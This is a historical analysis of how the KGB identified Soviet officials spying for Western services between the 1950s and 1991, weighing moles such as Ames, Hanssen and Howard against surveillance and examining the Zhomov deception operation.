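Most accounts attribute the exposure of Aleksandr Ogorodnik, the diplomat who killed himself in June 1977, to Karl Koecher. Koecher was a Czechoslovak intelligence agent who settled in the United States and became a translator for the CIA. He is usually said to have learned from material he translated that the CIA was interested in a Soviet diplomat in Bogotá, and to have told Prague, which informed Moscow.

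As a translator, Koecher might well have known where a source worked without knowing his name, which would fit the KGB's investigation inside the Foreign Ministry. But the KGB could have begun the same investigation if someone in Bogotá had reported Ogorodnik's behaviour, or if watchers in Moscow had noticed it. The case that Koecher betrayed Ogorodnik is plausible but mostly circumstantial, and it is weaker than the case that Howard betrayed Tolkachev.

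### What surveillance prevented

Surveillance made it harder for the CIA to accept volunteers in Moscow. More than a year passed between Tolkachev's first note and his first conversation with Guilsher, and almost another year passed before they met. In January 1978 headquarters refused contact partly because the Soviets had just expelled an American official. Headquarters had also withdrawn two officers from Moscow the previous year after the KGB discovered cases they were handling. Another expulsion would have removed an officer the CIA could not easily replace.

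In early 1977 the CIA was also cautious because it wanted to avoid a scandal before a visit by the incoming Secretary of State. Hoffman's *The billion dollar spy* describes an agency still influenced by James Angleton's suspicions. But fear of dangles was more reasonable in Moscow than elsewhere, because the KGB could follow any officer who answered one.

After the CIA accepted Tolkachev, surveillance limited how often it could meet him. In 1981 it did not meet him from March to November, to reduce the risk that the KGB would discover him by chance. In May 1982 it planned another pause of several months, which heavy surveillance extended until December. Between September and November 1983, five attempts to meet failed, two of them because no suitable officer could evade surveillance. After the scare at the institute, the CIA decided to meet him only about twice a year.

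The library's pass rules reduced what he could copy even more sharply, although nobody had identified him as a spy. In June 1980 he had delivered almost 200 rolls of film, enough for more than 4,000 photographs even at 24 to a roll. He delivered only 96 photographs at the April 1984 meeting and 90 in October. In January 1985 he handed over film of documents on Soviet fighters planned for the 1990s, but he had shot it in a toilet on a cloudy day and none of it was readable.

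The rules did not always make Tolkachev's work safer. He called extra meetings in the winter of 1981–82, largely to discuss the forged pass, and once smuggled his large camera into the office three days in a row. These improvisations gave the KGB more chances to catch him, but it missed them.

Western services also preferred to meet Soviet agents abroad. The CIA and MI6 held all their substantive meetings with Penkovsky in London and Paris, when he travelled with Soviet delegations. This preference favoured agents whom Moscow trusted to travel, such as diplomats and intelligence officers, over engineers who never left the country. It also makes surveillance look less effective than it was, because an agent who avoided contact in Moscow gave the watchers little to find, while a mole in Washington who could read his file could still name him.

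Surveillance must have discouraged some people from volunteering, though nobody can say how many. In 1979 Tolkachev wrote that he had decided to help the Americans five or six years earlier, but had waited until his son was older because he knew what the family would suffer if the KGB caught him. He considered approaching them at an American exhibition but thought it too dangerous. He also rejected contact with dissidents because he expected the "slightest suspicion" to ruin him. In his note of March 1, 1978, he told the CIA that he would give up if it ignored him again, in which case the Soviet Union would have kept his secrets without the KGB having to identify him.

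## How the KGB hid its moles behind false explanations

If a mole names ten agents and the KGB arrests all ten within a few months, the service that lost them may suspect that somebody named them. It can list everyone who knew about each agent and look for people who appear on every list. Ames would have been on every list, because he had access to all the cases the CIA lost in 1985 and 1986.

Ames's handlers recognised that the rapid arrests endangered him, and blamed the political leadership for their speed. But the speed also gave him some accidental protection. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA's spy catchers believed that a service with a mole would not suddenly arrest all the agents he knew about, because that would draw attention to him. One CIA officer recalled that the Soviets "were wrapping up our cases with reckless abandon". By the spy catchers'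 reasoning, this recklessness was evidence that there was no mole.

The KGB could not count on the CIA to keep reasoning this way, so it gave the Americans other explanations.

### Two false stories

The Senate committee dates the KGB's first efforts to October 1985. KGB officers told colleagues that Edward Lee Howard was mainly to blame for the exposed agents. This was partly true, and an officer who heard it and later defected would have repeated it in good faith. The KGB also left some of the agents Ames had named free for a time and gave them false reasons for the early arrests. These agents passed the false reasons on to the CIA, and the KGB then arrested them too. One prisoner contacted a person in the United States so that the FBI would think he was safe.

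From 1986, as Orleans describes, the KGB promoted two larger stories. One was that it had penetrated the CIA's station in the Moscow embassy by technical means. The other was that it had caught the agents without inside help, because the Second Chief Directorate's surveillance was so good and the CIA's methods in Moscow were so poor.

Either story would have led the CIA to look for the fault in Moscow. It might have searched the embassy for hidden equipment or criticised its officers for missing the men who followed them, but it would have had no reason to examine its staff at headquarters. The surveillance story fit Leonid Poleshchuk's case better than Valeriy Martynov's. The CIA had arranged to leave money for Poleshchuk in Moscow, and the KGB could claim to have discovered the hiding place. Martynov, however, had spied in Washington, and the KGB arrested him as soon as he landed in Moscow.

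Between March and October 1986, an anonymous correspondent whom the CIA called Mister X sent six letters to a CIA officer in Bonn. He said he was a KGB officer and that a technical penetration of the CIA's Moscow station had exposed an agent the CIA had recently lost. The CIA later concluded that Mister X was fictional and that his letters were disinformation.

Letters took little effort and put no KGB officer at risk. But the CIA could not properly question their author or confirm that he had access to what he claimed to know.

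### The CIA's own explanations

The CIA was already considering similar explanations. According to its Inspector General, the agency began to examine three possibilities in late 1985: mistakes by the agents or their handlers, an intrusion into the Moscow station or the CIA's communications, and a mole.

The CIA tested its communications in late 1985, and the KGB did not react, which weakened the theory that the communications were compromised. Mister X's letters, which began a few months later, gave the CIA a reason to keep investigating that theory.

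In January 1986 the Soviet and East European Division sharply reduced the number of people who could read messages from the field or know about new agents. The new agents seemed to survive, and some officers later concluded that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a problem. But new agents could also have survived because a mole had changed jobs, and Ames had left his post for full-time language training in October 1985.

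William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, asked a former head of the Directorate of Operations to review the lost cases. The reviewer's memorandum concluded that problems evident in each case could explain its loss, and apparently also mentioned the possibility of a technical penetration. The idea that each case had contained "the seeds of its own destruction" lost favour over the years, but the CIA never entirely rejected it.

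This review was weak because almost any long espionage case contains mistakes. Adolf Tolkachev's did, and he survived for years. To show that mistakes explained the losses, the CIA would have had to find more or worse mistakes in the lost cases than in the surviving ones. According to the Senate committee, even the task force that took over the question in October 1986 never made a comprehensive study of the surviving cases.

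The review also did not explain why so many cases had failed together. If an agency has thirty agents, and each has a one in ten chance of being caught in any year through his own mistakes or his handler's, it should expect to lose about three a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing fifteen or more in a year is less than one in ten million. Nobody knows the real risks, but a sudden run of losses on this scale points to a common cause, such as a mole, a technical penetration or a great improvement in Soviet surveillance. The KGB's surveillance story therefore offered a cause that was missing from the CIA's own explanation.

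Howard's betrayal could explain only some of the losses. By mid-1988 the CIA had counted sixteen recruited agents lost in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known about seven others, which left six he could not have betrayed.

A real espionage case gave the technical theory new support. In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the US embassy in Vienna, confessed to a relationship with the KGB during his earlier posting in Moscow. Another guard told investigators that Lonetree had let KGB officers into the Moscow embassy, but later withdrew the statement. The CIA's task force spent several months investigating whether KGB officers had read CIA records there. By the end of August 1987 most of its members had given up the idea.

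The Lonetree case gave the KGB a distraction it did not need to invent. Ames, then in Rome, wrote to his handlers in September 1987 that Lonetree might divert attention from him. By then the task force had largely lost interest in Lonetree, but at a meeting in February 1988, CIA and FBI investigators still thought that a technical penetration of the embassy could explain most of the losses.

### Why the CIA listened to a staff officer

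The KGB needed a more credible messenger than Mister X for the surveillance story and chose Aleksandr Zhomov. Orleans's study in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence is the fullest public account of the operation. It uses only public material, including memoirs by CIA officers who worked on the case, because the original documents remain secret.

Zhomov was 32 and had spent ten years in the KGB. He belonged to the department that worked against the Americans in Moscow, spoke almost perfect English and supervised the teams that followed CIA officers every day. On December 22, 1986, his chief, Valentin Klimenko, reportedly met him away from KGB premises and gave him a month to plan "something special" for the Americans.

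The KGB had usually avoided using its own staff officers as dangles, because one who really changed sides could tell the Americans how his department worked. KGB officers were also afraid to release true information through a double agent, since a superior might later decide it had been too valuable and punish them. KGB dangles therefore tended to offer little valuable information, which made them easier to recognise.

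In 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA officer, studied volunteers whom James Angleton had condemned as false and concluded that most were probably genuine. He also found that the KGB had not used a staff officer as a dangle in any of these cases. Many people in the CIA's Soviet division came to treat this finding as a rule, and FBI officers held a similar view. Nothing public suggests that Gerber himself thought the KGB would never use a staff officer this way.

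Ames probably told the KGB about this rule. In his first letter he described volunteers whom the CIA had recognised as false, so the KGB learned what had failed to convince the Americans. He later advised his handlers on how to make their dangles more convincing. Orleans thinks this advice may have shaped the Zhomov operation. The choice of a staff officer is consistent with that, but no public document proves the connection.

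### How Zhomov controlled the contact

Zhomov approached Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief, in the last car of the Red Arrow, the night train between Moscow and Leningrad. He gave Downing recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, along with a long note that described his job accurately but didn't give his name. He said that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing, and that he would spy for the CIA because he wanted to move to America.

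The note also gave instructions for further contact. Every Friday night Downing was to park at one of several restaurants or cinemas, leave his car unlocked and go inside. Zhomov would then get into the car on the pretext of searching Downing's briefcase for diplomatic mail. He would leave documents in the briefcase and take any message Downing had put in a marked envelope. They could also exchange packages on the train, which Downing took every three months.

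Downing spent every Friday night at one of the places on the list. Zhomov came only about once a month, and Downing could not predict when.

This arrangement prevented the CIA from questioning Zhomov at length. The agency could send him written questions, but he had weeks to prepare his answers with his superiors and could ignore any question he didn't want to answer. If Downing asked for a longer meeting in Moscow, Zhomov could reply that his own surveillance teams would notice his absence. He could not meet the CIA abroad, because officers in his directorate had no professional reason to leave the country. The same restrictions also protected the KGB by making it harder for Zhomov to defect.

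### The truth that made the lie credible

In June 1987 Zhomov warned the CIA that the KGB was about to send it a series of false volunteers. He said the KGB wanted to keep the Moscow station too busy for real ones. Over about five months from July, people who matched his descriptions offered their services, so the CIA could see that his warning was accurate.

The CIA then accepted these people as agents although it knew they were false. It wanted to protect Zhomov, who had warned it of the plan, and if it had turned all the false agents away, the KGB might have suspected that someone had warned the CIA. The false agents soon took up most of the station's officers and time, so accepting them helped the KGB's plan succeed.

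Zhomov also delivered a list of the CIA agents whom the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986. According to Orleans, the list was complete and gave each agent's fate correctly. It attributed all the losses to the Second Chief Directorate's skill, helped by the CIA's poor work. The KGB lost little by revealing the true part, since these agents were already dead or in its hands. But the CIA could check the names against its own records, and their accuracy made the rest of the list more believable.

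Accounts disagree on the dates. Orleans says the list was delivered in June but doesn't make the year clear. The Senate committee does not name Zhomov, but says that a KGB officer gave the CIA similar information on five cases in June 1988. This was probably the same operation. A memoir by two CIA officers dates Zhomov's first approach to June 1988, but Orleans prefers May 1987 because most of the evidence supports it. If Zhomov first approached the CIA in 1987 and delivered the list in June 1988, the KGB spent about a year earning the CIA's trust before exploiting it.

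### Warning signs and the failed escape

Gerber, who now headed the Soviet division, and his deputy Paul Redmond were suspicious of Zhomov from the beginning. They accepted him because a genuine officer would be valuable and a false one might reveal what the KGB wanted them to believe. This was sensible, but the CIA had to decide whether he was genuine to benefit from it. If he was false, his claim that surveillance had caught the agents was a reason to think they had been caught some other way. The CIA took three years to reach a firm decision.

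After his first reports, Zhomov supplied nothing that was certain to hurt the KGB. He said he had only limited access to information that a man in his position should have been able to get. The division's counterintelligence officers wanted to test him with harder questions, but some of its leaders worried that this would "make him mad". When the CIA did ask them, his answers were "vague or improbable". He said he was saving his best secrets until he was safely in America, yet he never asked when the CIA would get him out.

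The KGB also made a careless mistake that exposed two of the false volunteers. The Moscow station apparently blamed the mistake on the Second Chief Directorate's habitually poor work. But according to Zhomov, the same directorate had become so skilful that it could catch the CIA's best agents without help.

In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former officer of the directorate, defected in New Jersey. Papushin, who did not know that Zhomov was in contact with the CIA, recognised him in a photograph and said that Zhomov was happily married and devoted to his daughter. This contradicted Zhomov's stated motive, though a colleague might not have known about trouble in the marriage.

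Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation. A real agent might ration his secrets to make sure the CIA rescued him, and he might avoid meetings out of fear. By April 1990 the five people at headquarters who knew about the case were taking an informal vote after each exchange with him. A majority judged him genuine in only about half of the votes.

The CIA tested whether Zhomov was a genuine agent by offering him an escape. It expected that a genuine agent would accept and that the KGB could not let a false one leave. Zhomov agreed and supplied photographs for an American passport, which the CIA altered and left for him at a dead drop in Moscow. He was to set out for Estonia on July 10, 1990, and take a ferry to Helsinki.

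Zhomov had not arrived by July 14. That night Mike Cline, Downing's successor, took the Red Arrow with his wife in case Zhomov tried to explain himself. A man who may have been Zhomov slipped her an angry note. It said the identity in the passport was too dangerous to use and that he would have to lie low. In Leningrad the Clines saw Zhomov openly working with the team following them. The CIA concluded that the KGB had controlled him all along.

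The KGB got a CIA passport, an escape route, a list of the questions that worried the Americans, and probably a lot of money. Zhomov's reports on false volunteers had also apparently led the CIA in 1989 to discard information from Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine source. Ames was one of the few people at the CIA who disagreed.

Ames seems not to have known that Zhomov was working to protect him. In 1990 he warned the KGB that the CIA had a source in the Second Chief Directorate, and his handler assured him that the source would not betray him. Orleans suggests that the KGB could also use the warning to test Ames by comparing his report with what it already knew.

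### How much time the KGB gained

Orleans finds no evidence that the Soviet division ever accepted the surveillance story as fact. At most, its officers thought it was worth investigating. The story did play on a fear in the Moscow station, where some officers had already begun to suspect that the KGB could follow them without being seen.

The KGB may only have wanted to gain time. The Senate committee reports that Zhomov's apparent information took a lot of time to analyze over the next two years. CIA investigators were still studying it in late 1989, when a colleague of Ames first reported his unexplained wealth. They also had to assess each of the KGB's other deceptions separately, and could not confirm whether some of them were deceptions until after Ames's arrest.

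But the CIA was reluctant to suspect its own people even before Zhomov appeared. In 1986 a presidential advisory board that had studied the Howard case said the Soviet division was unable to "think the unthinkable". That June, Casey criticised the Directorate of Operations (DO) for its "unwillingness to accept even as a possibility a DO officer committing espionage". The task force he got that autumn had four members. According to the CIA Inspector General, nobody in those early years made a comprehensive list of the officers with access to the lost cases. Some managers in the Soviet division later said they had not pressed the search because they were suspects themselves and did not want to seem to influence it.

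By late 1986 CIA counterintelligence officers were beginning to see a pattern in the KGB's deceptions. This could have helped the search, because a service that works hard to explain its successes may be hiding their real source. But the Senate committee found that recognising a deception did not bring the investigators any closer to concluding that the KGB was protecting a mole.

The Inspector General attributed at least two years of the delay in identifying Ames to the CIA's failure to put enough people on his finances. The Spokesman-Review's *Cia Blamed For Soviet Spy's Success* reports that the Justice Department's Inspector General also gave the CIA "the primary responsibility" for investigators' failure to focus on Ames in the late 1980s. The KGB's campaign may also have contributed to the delay, since it occupied some of the few people available. But the CIA's reluctance began earlier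 and affected every stage of the search, so it probably caused more of the delay than Zhomov, who mainly gave the agency another respectable reason to look elsewhere.

### What the deception did to the evidence

Some of the evidence that Soviet surveillance caught Western spies comes from the KGB's effort to protect Ames. The clearest example is Zhomov's list, which gave false causes for real arrests. As part of the same effort, other Soviet officials told CIA officers that American methods were careless. A historian who treated each of these accounts as independent evidence of the skill of Soviet surveillance would be counting one KGB story several times.

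Other claims from those years deserve similar suspicion. Pravda published a misleading account of Dmitri Polyakov's capture in January 1990, while Ames was still working for the CIA. No known document connects the account with the campaign, but it would also have helped hide Ames.

Concealment was still necessary after Ames's arrest in 1994, because Robert Hanssen remained undiscovered until 2001. Blaming Ames for agents whom both men had betrayed was accurate but incomplete, and it gave the Americans less reason to look for a second mole. Among later Russian memoirs, Klimenko's 2018 account of the Zhomov case contradicted the English-language sources on important points and nothing else supported it, so Orleans set it aside. The English-language sources rely heavily on the CIA's side, whose officers also had an interest in describing the deception as formidable.

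Some stories about surveillance may still be true. The KGB's campaign to protect Ames cannot have shaped what CIA files recorded about Tolkachev's meetings before 1985, or about the letter the CIA mistakenly mailed to Pyotr Popov in 1959. A cover story can also be accurate about how the KGB confirmed its suspicions and false only about what first raised them.

A false surveillance story does not prove that Ames supplied the lead. Oleg Gordievsky was recalled before the date on which Ames says he named him, and Leslie Wiser, who ran the FBI's investigation of Ames, told Smithsonian Magazine that "the timeline just didn't work."

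## Counting the cases

Western and Russian accounts suggest how the KGB came to suspect thirteen named Soviets of spying for Western services between the early 1950s and 1991. A mole is a credible source of the first lead in eleven of these cases, and the only credible source in four. The other seven have at least one other plausible explanation.

The table leaves out people whom no Western service accepted as an agent, such as Aleksandr Cherepanov, whose papers the US embassy returned. It also leaves out Sergey Fedorenko, whom Ames betrayed but the KGB never arrested. "Service" means the Western service that ran the agent. The last column rates the evidence for the first lead, not the evidence that the man was a spy.

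| Agent | Service | Years active | First lead | Corroboration | Fate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyotr Popov (GRU) | CIA | 1953–58 | Blake, or watchers who saw an American post a letter | The letter | Executed | Low |
| Oleg Penkovsky (GRU) | CIA, MI6 | 1961–62 | Watchers following Janet Chisholm | Further surveillance | Executed | Low |
| Aleksandr Ogorodnik (Foreign Ministry) | CIA | Until 1977 | Koecher, or Soviet surveillance | KGB inquiry in the ministry | Killed himself, 1977 | Low |
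| Dmitri Polyakov (GRU) | FBI, CIA | 1961–80 | Hanssen, or Soviet military counterintelligence | Ames | Executed, 1988 | Medium |
| Adolf Tolkachev (radar engineer) | CIA | 1979–85 | Howard | Ames; ambush at a meeting | Executed, 1986 | High |
| Oleg Gordievsky (KGB) | MI6 | 1974–85 | Unexplained | Questioning under drugs, without enough proof | Escaped, 1985 | Low |
| Sergei Bokhan (GRU) | CIA | 1975–85 | Unexplained | None known | Escaped, 1985 | Low |
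| Leonid Poleshchuk (KGB) | CIA | Early 1970s; again until 1985 | Unexplained | Ames; his own admissions | Executed, 1986 | Low |
| Sergey Motorin (KGB) | FBI | 1983–85 | Ames | Hanssen; money from the FBI | Executed, 1987 | High |
| Valeriy Martynov (KGB) | FBI, CIA | 1982–85 | Ames | Hanssen | Executed, 1987 | High |
| Boris Yuzhin (KGB) | FBI | From 1978 | Soviet internal inquiry, or Ames | Hanssen | Prison; freed 1992 | Low |
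| Gennadi Varenik (KGB) | CIA | 1985 | Ames | Unclear | Executed | Medium |
| Vladimir Potashov (research institute) | CIA | Until 1986 | Ames | Interrogation | Prison; freed 1992 | Medium |

Varenik was a KGB major in Bonn who posed as a TASS correspondent. According to Time's *One Double Agent's Tale*, he had been informing the CIA for seven months when Moscow suddenly recalled him in November 1985. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that Soviet authorities took an unnamed source into custody in Europe that month, who may have been Varenik. The CIA had concluded that Howard knew nothing about that source, so if he was Varenik, Ames is more likely to have betrayed him.

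The evidence on Potashov is thinner. Time lists him among the agents Ames betrayed, but he lived in Moscow, where the KGB could watch him, and the KGB arrested him more than a year after Ames's large delivery of documents. No known account gives another cause, so his case counts here as one in which a mole is the only credible lead.

### Two shares

The strict count includes only Martynov, Motorin, Varenik and Potashov. That gives 4 ÷ 13, or 31 percent.

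The generous count adds seven men: Polyakov, Yuzhin, Popov, Ogorodnik, Gordievsky, Bokhan and Poleshchuk. That makes 11 of 13 cases, or 85 percent. The strict count leaves out Polyakov because KGB investigators said military counterintelligence officers had wanted to investigate him long before his arrest, and nobody knows whether those officers had heard of Hanssen's report.

Neither count includes Penkovsky or Tolkachev. A mole may have helped to expose Penkovsky, but the evidence is mostly what retired Soviet officers told Tennent Bagley. Tolkachev's case is much clearer, but Howard was a former employee and so not strictly a mole. If the claim is the broader one that the names came out of Western services, Tolkachev belongs in both counts. The strict share then becomes 5 of 13, or 38 percent, and the generous share 12 of 13, or 92 percent.

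By an equally generous count, surveillance could account for 5 of the 13 cases, or 38 percent. It is the leading explanation for Penkovsky, and it or some other internal Soviet check is a credible candidate for Popov, Ogorodnik, Polyakov and Yuzhin. The generous shares for moles and surveillance add up to more than 100 percent because four men are counted in both.

These thirteen men are the Soviet officials who spied for the West about whom Western investigators, journalists, relatives and former officers happened to publish enough. Because they are not a random sample, it would be a mistake to attach a margin of error to the percentages or apply them to all Western agents.

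The table is incomplete even for the agents Ames named. *Time* reported that the Soviets executed ten of them, and at most six of those are in the table. If Ames was the only credible source of the first lead to four more men, the strict share would rise to 8 of 17, or 47 percent, and the generous share to 15 of 17, or 88 percent. But their cases might be as complicated as Poleshchuk's.

### Dependence on 1985 and 1986

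The KGB arrested or tried to recall ten of the thirteen men in 1985 and 1986. The other three were Popov, Penkovsky and Ogorodnik. A mole is a credible explanation for how the KGB found two of these three, but both cases have other credible explanations.

Polyakov could also count as an earlier case, since Hanssen probably named him around 1979. There would then be four cases outside 1985–86, and a mole would be a credible candidate in three of them but the only credible lead in none. Either way, all the cases in the strict count are losses from 1985–86.

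It also depends entirely on Ames, who supplied the first lead in all four of its cases. Because all four arrests followed from one man's decision to sell his files, they are closer to one piece of evidence than four about how the KGB usually found spies. The evidence that moles exposed Western agents is therefore strong for the mid-1980s, but for the three decades before then it consists of a few disputed cases.

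The table may give too little weight to the earlier moles. George Blake had access to the names of many British agents in Berlin, but the table includes none of them. If more of their cases were public and involved Soviet officials, the 1950s might look more like the 1980s in the table.

### The official totals

The best-known official figure comes from the Senate committee, which counted more than twenty operations that the Soviets discovered in 1985 and 1986. An operation is not necessarily one agent. The committee judged that Howard could plausibly account for fewer than half of these operations, and said that the Americans had also lost other intelligence activities that he had clearly not known about.

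By mid-1988 the CIA had counted sixteen lost agents, and Howard knew or might have known about ten of them. Ten is well over half of the sixteen agents but less than half of the twenty-one operations, so Howard can look like the main culprit or a secondary one depending on which total is used.

Estimates of the deaths Ames caused also vary. *Aldrich Ames* (2026), an obituary from the Association of Former Intelligence Officers (AFIO), puts them at ten or more, including agents of allied services. *Aldrich Ames and Me* (2026), a recollection by Colin Thompson, a former senior CIA officer who knew Ames, puts them at about fifteen. Because it is a recollection, its figure deserves less weight than a list of names would. "At least ten" is safer and is compatible with fifteen.

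The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reports that Hanssen compromised dozens of human sources, at least three of whom the Soviets executed. This figure covers all of his spying, from 1979 to 2001, while the Senate committee's figure covers two years.

Hanssen's three executions overlap with Ames's ten because both moles named Martynov and Motorin, so the combined total is less than thirteen. If the third man is Polyakov, as seems likely, all three may be among Ames's ten, which would leave the total at ten. Tolkachev would likewise be counted twice in any sum that includes Howard's victims. *Time*'s figure of three dozen lost agents probably overlaps heavily with both the operations counted by the Senate committee and the Inspector General's dozens of sources.

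### Removing one mole at a time

If Ames had never walked into the Soviet embassy, Howard would still have led the KGB to Tolkachev. Hanssen would still have named Martynov, Motorin and Yuzhin in October 1985, less than four months after Ames did. The GRU would still have had Hanssen's old report on Polyakov. And if Ames is right about his dates, the KGB already suspected Gordievsky, Bokhan and Poleshchuk. Of the ten men from 1985 and 1986, only Varenik and Potashov had no other known source of exposure.

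This makes Ames look less important than he was. He handed over documents and the KGB knew who he was, so it could trust him more than an anonymous letter. Without Ames, the KGB might have taken Hanssen for an American provocation, or spent a long time checking his claims while Martynov stayed in Washington under the FBI's protection. Polyakov's case shows that a name from an anonymous source could go unused for years. Ames also gave the KGB many more names than Hanssen's first letter did.

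Without Hanssen, the KGB would have lacked confirmation of Ames's reports on Martynov, Motorin and Yuzhin, but it would still have had their names and probably would have arrested all three eventually. Polyakov might have stayed in New Delhi longer, if Hanssen's report caused his recall, but Ames would still have named him in 1985.

Without Howard, Tolkachev would probably have gained only a little time. Ames gave the KGB documents identifying Tolkachev on the same day it ambushed his case officer. The KGB would not have been waiting at that meeting, and Tolkachev might have handed over one more package, but he lived in Moscow and had no quick way out.

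It is harder to judge how the earlier cases would have gone without Blake or Karl Koecher, because their part in them is uncertain. The misdirected letter might have exposed Popov even if Blake had told Moscow nothing. If Koecher prompted the KGB's inquiry at the Foreign Ministry, Ogorodnik might have survived without him, but the inquiry may have had another origin.

If the Americans had caught Ames, Hanssen or Howard in the summer of 1985, they would have protected fewer agents than his list of victims suggests, because another of the three volunteers had named or was about to name many of the same people. Because of this overlap, each man's share of the losses depends on whether a loss is attributed to the first mole to supply the name or to the one the KGB believed.

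### Three men under suspicion in May 1985

Gordievsky, Bokhan and Poleshchuk are the most awkward cases in the table. Ames admitted betraying all three, but said he did so on June 13, 1985. Moves against all three had begun by then. The KGB summoned Gordievsky from London on May 17. The cable intended to bring Bokhan home reached Athens by May 21, and the false offer of an apartment reached Poleshchuk's family in Lagos that month.

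The Senate committee's account supports the dates that the men and their families remember. The committee reports that CIA officials began to sense a security problem in May, several weeks before Ames delivered his list, when Moscow suddenly recalled one of their sources. It does not name him, but Bokhan fits the description.

The KGB's suspicion of Gordievsky was probably recent. It had promoted him to head its London station only a few months earlier, and he told Smithsonian Magazine that he noticed nothing wrong when he visited headquarters in January. If the KGB already doubted him then, it took a great risk by letting him return to London, where he could have defected. The lead therefore probably arrived between January and the middle of May.

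One explanation is that Ames named the men earlier than he said. He had been in contact with the KGB since April 16, so this would explain why the three recalls came so close together without requiring another traitor. Ames admitted that he drank heavily before his meetings with the KGB, so he may have honestly mistaken the date.

But an error of a few weeks does not easily explain all three recalls. Ames collected his first $50,000 on May 17, the day Gordievsky received his summons. Even if Ames handed over names at that meeting, the KGB would have had to identify Gordievsky and order him home within hours. Names delivered that day could explain the cable to Bokhan four days later, and perhaps the letter to Lagos. To account for all three recalls, Ames must have named at least Gordievsky by his visit to the embassy on May 15, and more plausibly in April.

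If Ames betrayed Gordievsky in April, he was wrong about the order of events as well as the date. He consistently told the FBI, the CIA and the Senate committee that he had begun by naming two or three false agents the KGB already controlled. Writing to *Smithsonian Magazine* from prison, he said he was "quite sure" that he gave no other names before June 13. It is hard to confuse selling worthless names with selling real ones, so in that case he was probably lying.

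Ames had little to gain legally by lying about this, since he had already admitted betraying virtually every Soviet agent he knew about, and his wife's shorter sentence depended on his full cooperation. But he had a personal reason to lie. He described his first approach as a clever trick on the KGB that harmed nobody, and said his serious betrayal came later, in something like a state of shock. If he had offered to betray Gordievsky for $50,000 at the start, that story would be false.

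The KGB's payment of $50,000 does not show whether Ames had provided anything better than the names of its own false agents. The sum was large for those names alone, which might suggest that he had. But the KGB also learned that the head of the CIA's Soviet counterintelligence branch wanted to work for it, and that alone was worth far more than it paid. His position would also explain why Viktor Cherkashin flew to Moscow to report on him in person.

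A second explanation is that another mole gave the KGB the three names. According to *Smithsonian Magazine*, American investigators established that neither Howard nor Hanssen had access to the identities of all the agents betrayed in 1985. Howard could still have betrayed one of the three. The Senate committee believed that he met the KGB in January and May of that year, which fits the dates. But he had trained for work in Moscow and left the CIA in 1983, so he is unlikely to have known about a British agent in London or Poleshchuk's renewed spying in Nigeria. Hanssen had broken off contact with the GRU in 1981 and did not write to the KGB until October 1985.

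A third possibility is that the KGB got its leads some other way, such as from an intercepted message or a mistake by the agents or their handlers. The KGB interrogated Gordievsky but did not arrest him, which is consistent with a weak lead. But separate mistakes in London, Athens and Lagos would have had to come to light at almost the same time. A single intercept could explain all three cases only if it came from somewhere that handled them all, which again suggests CIA headquarters. Some experienced American counterintelligence officers doubted this explanation for the losses.

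The timing makes Ames the most likely source. He had access to all three names, and during the weeks of the recalls he was in touch with the KGB and wanted its money. If another mole named the men, it would be a remarkable coincidence that he did so in those same weeks and that Ames independently named the same three a few weeks later. But this is an inference from dates. Gordievsky was convinced that Ames had betrayed him, but he had no inside knowledge of how the KGB first learned his name.

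If Ames or another mole supplied all three leads, the strict share rises from 4 to 7 of 13, or 54 percent. If none came from a mole, the generous share falls from 11 to 8 of 13, or 62 percent.

### The suspected fourth mole

Some Americans who worked on these cases believe that, besides Howard, Ames and Hanssen, a fourth traitor escaped detection. They call him the fourth mole, or the fourth man. Leslie Wiser of the FBI flew to London in July 1994 to question Gordievsky about the dates. He told *Smithsonian Magazine* that he came away thinking there was a "strong possibility" that someone else in American intelligence had betrayed Gordievsky.

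John F. Lewis Jr., a former head of the FBI's national security division, also believed in a fourth mole because of anomalies that investigators could not explain. Milton Bearden, a former senior CIA officer, said friends from MI6 were sure there was one, "either one of ours or theirs". A British mole might explain Gordievsky's recall, but would less obviously explain what happened to the other two, who were CIA agents, unless the CIA had told the British about them.

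These men knew the evidence far better than outsiders, and suspicions like theirs had been right before. After Ames's arrest in 1994, investigators kept looking for another spy who could account for the remaining losses, and in 2001 they arrested Hanssen. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *No Letup in Search for 'the 4th Man'* argues that even then there "had to be another traitor". That claim is too strong for the May 1985 cases, because it assumes that Ames told the truth about his dates and that no message or mistake gave the agents away.

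The Intercept (2022) describes more evidence, from a book by Robert Baer, a former CIA officer. In 1988 a CIA officer in Addis Ababa met Alexander Zaporozhsky, a KGB officer who became an American source. Over the following years Zaporozhsky suggested that the KGB had one mole in the CIA and another in the FBI, whom it called "Karat" and "Rubine", but he did not know their real names. These could be Ames, who worked for the CIA, and Hanssen, who worked for the FBI. The clue would imply a fourth mole only if other details about the CIA mole ruled out Ames.

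Cherkashin wrote in his memoir that it is "undeniable" that the KGB ran a fourth mole. He was in a position to know, but a retired KGB officer also had reason to say so even if it was false. The claim could lead the Americans to suspect one another again without any further effort by Moscow. In the 1960s, James Angleton's search for a mole paralysed the CIA's Soviet operations and damaged the careers of many innocent officers.

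Ames died in a federal prison in January 2026, so investigators can no longer question him about the spring of 1985. The FBI declined to tell *Smithsonian Magazine* whether the search Wiser began was still going on.

### Cases missing from the record

The table probably misses some spies the KGB caught through surveillance. If the KGB caught a Soviet engineer the first time he tried to approach an American diplomat, no Western service would have had a file on him. His own government would have had little reason to publicise the case, and his family might not have known what he had done. Men like Tolkachev became famous because they spied for years before surveillance could stop them.

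This bias could change the result. If the KGB caught ten more Western agents through surveillance alone and their cases never became public, the generous share for moles would fall from 11 of 13 to 11 of 23, or 48 percent. Ten unknown cases between 1953 and 1991 would be only about one every four years. Nobody knows how many such cases there were, if any, and the number also depends on whether to count volunteers whom the KGB stopped before a Western service accepted them.

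The count is also biased in the other direction, because losses can't be attributed to a mole nobody has identified. Some cases that look like surveillance or bad luck may have begun with a betrayal. The FBI did not receive information identifying Hanssen as a mole until late 2000, so earlier accounts did not blame him for any of the losses. The Moscow Times' *Ames' Russian Victim Was U.S. Spying 'Jewel'*, written after Ames's arrest, blamed Ames for Polyakov's execution, which was reasonable at the time but left out Hanssen's role.

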